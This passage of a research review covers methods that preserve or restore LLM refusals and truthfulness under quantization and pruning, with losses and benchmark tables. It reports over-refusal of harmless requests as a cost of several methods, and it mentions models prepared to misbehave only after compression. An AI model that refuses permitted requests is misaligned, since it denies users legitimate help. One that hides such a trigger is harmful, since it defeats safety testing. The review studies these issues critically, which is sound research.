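Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, build safety into quantization itself. Their method, CAQ, starts from a quantizer that rotates and rescales weights and activations before rounding both to 4 bits. The usual way to choose these transformations is to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's. CAQ also pushes them away from those of the pre-trained model, the version from before the developers taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

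L = KL(chat model ‖ quantized) − α KL(pre-trained model ‖ quantized)

The first term covers the 500 tokens that are most likely under the chat model, and the second covers the 500 tokens for which the chat and pre-trained models' predictions differ most. α is 0.75.

CAQ uses 128 ordinary WikiText samples and no safety data, so it cannot overfit to harmful test requests. Quantizing Llama-2-7B took about 26 minutes, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it builds on, and the finished model runs no slower. The table shows SafetyBench accuracy:

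| Model | Pre-trained | Chat model | OSTQuant, 4 bits | CAQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

CAQ recovered about half of the lost SafetyBench score on Llama-3.1-8B but improved Qwen's score by only 0.3 points. CAQ's average accuracy on 11 language tasks was 0.2 points higher than OSTQuant's on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.1 points lower on Llama-2-7B. SafetyBench tests whether a model picks the safe option, not whether it refuses a harmful request, so these results do not establish that CAQ preserves refusals.

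The loss could also encourage too much caution. Suppose the chat model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a refusing token and 0.4 to a complying one, while the pre-trained model assigns 0.5 to each. With α = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the quantized model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, which makes refusal more likely than in the chat model. The method changes the weights only through the transformations and rounding, which limits how far the quantized model can overshoot. Testing both models on harmless requests would show whether the quantized model refuses more of them.

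Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use 8-bit quantization to restore refusals that a model has lost through fine-tuning. They first train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the original chat model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless requests. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scaling and clipping so that harmless requests produce nearly the same outputs as before, while harmful ones move further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. The loss for a harmful request is

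log(1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b)))

where h is the activation and w and b define the boundary. At 3 units on the harmful side the loss is about 0.05, and at 3 units on the other side it is about 3.05.

Q-realign was tested on Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca data in which 5–20% of the examples were malicious. The fine-tuning raised the model's rate of harmful replies on AdvBench to 40–51%, and Q-realign lowered it to 8–11%. Average MMLU accuracy across the fine-tuned models, including one fine-tuned on clean data, fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. The procedure takes less than 40 minutes on a single consumer GPU. Because the damage came from fine-tuning, the result does not show how well the method would repair losses caused by rounding. MMLU also does not measure whether the model refuses more harmless requests.

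### Truthfulness data in calibration

A simple classifier can often predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve the signals that make this possible. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity with Wanda had made such classifiers less accurate.

They first pruned less from the layers whose activations best separated true statements from false ones. This worked worse than pruning every layer equally, apparently because it removed too many important weights from the other layers. Their final method, TPLO, therefore sets the sparsity of each of the first ten layers by how many unusually high Wanda scores it contains, and keeps the truth-based allocation in later layers. They also added questions and correct answers from TruthfulQA, which GPT-4o had expanded, to the usual C4 calibration text.

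At 50% sparsity, classifiers trained on the pruned model's activations classified simple statements as true or false with 88% accuracy. The statements covered subjects such as cities, animals and inventors, and differed from TruthfulQA's questions. However, a model can represent a statement as false internally and still generate it. Fu and colleagues also report better answers on TruthfulQA, but this is weaker evidence because they calibrated on material from the same benchmark. TPLO leaves overall sparsity unchanged, so it uses no more memory than ordinary pruning.

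### Pruning weights linked to unsafe answers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, use pruning to make a model safer rather than smaller. The "tickets" are small sets of connections that they believe cause unsafe answers. The method works as follows:

1. It collects safe and unsafe replies from the model itself, labels them with Llama Guard, and selects 32 varied examples of each.
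2. It computes Wanda scores for both groups, counting only the activations from the replies.
3. It divides each weight's unsafe score by its safe score, to find weights that matter much more for unsafe replies.
4. It prunes 10% of the matrix with the highest combined score, recalculates, and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model's weights.

A slower version compares several pruning sequences and keeps those that make unsafe replies less likely without making safe ones less likely. The table shows its results. A judge model rated usefulness out of ten.

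| Model | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO version | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

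The method works on an 8-bit build, so a developer could apply it after quantization. It also lowered the success rates of four jailbreak methods on Mistral-7B from 46–54% to 1–22%. But all five models in the table became less useful, and all except the SimPO model refused more harmless requests. The researchers do not explain this exception.

Si and colleagues describe the result as a good balance between safety and usability. That description is generous for Mistral-7B, which refused nearly half of the harmless requests afterwards. A long safety prompt eliminated unsafe replies without changing any weights, and the model's usefulness was slightly higher than with pruning (7.33). However, the model refused even more harmless requests (59.7%), and the prompt made each query slower.

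Pruning Mistral-7B took about 41 minutes with the slower version and under 8 minutes with the fast one, using 18 gigabytes of GPU memory. The prompts used to find unsafe weights and the test requests came from different collections. A text comparison found no near-duplicates between them, though the two sets were moderately similar. Llama Guard labelled both the examples and the test replies, so the method may partly have removed the kinds of answers that this classifier detects. A second judge gave the same label as Llama Guard 84% of the time.

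Wei and colleagues removed a similar share of weights to Si and colleagues, but with the opposite effect on refusal, so the total number of weights removed is a poor guide to whether pruning will make a model safer. In the three Mistral models, Si and colleagues' method always selected the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts, the same types of matrices that AIRD edits.

### How the remedies compare

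| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Safety data and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Weight Protection | Keeps 60% of weights in 16 bits | About 11 bits per weight | AdvBench for scoring, other requests for testing |
| *Q-resafe* | Fine-tunes selected weights after quantization | 1.2 GPU-hours | Harmless chats in the clearest test, AdvBench for testing |
| Wee and colleagues | Transformations before rounding | About 4 extra minutes | No safety data, multiple-choice test |
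| Tan and colleagues | Scaling and clipping during quantization | Under 40 minutes | Harmful instructions for the classifiers, AdvBench for testing |
| Fu and colleagues | Sparsity of each layer and calibration text | No extra memory | TruthfulQA for calibration, partly for testing |
| Si and colleagues | Removes about 3% of weights | 8–41 minutes, more over-refusal | Separate but moderately similar requests |

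For restoring refusals in a 4-bit model, the evidence is strongest for Q-resafe, because it brought the attack success rate close to the original model's without training on harmful requests. It still needs to be tested for over-refusal and on newer models. Where memory allows, ordinary 8-bit quantization is simpler and uses less memory than protecting 60% of the weights.

A repaired model also needs the same tests as any other compressed build, since the repair may change its behaviour in new ways. *Q-resafe* cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) showing that someone can prepare a model to behave well until a user compresses it, so safety tests on the original model are not enough.
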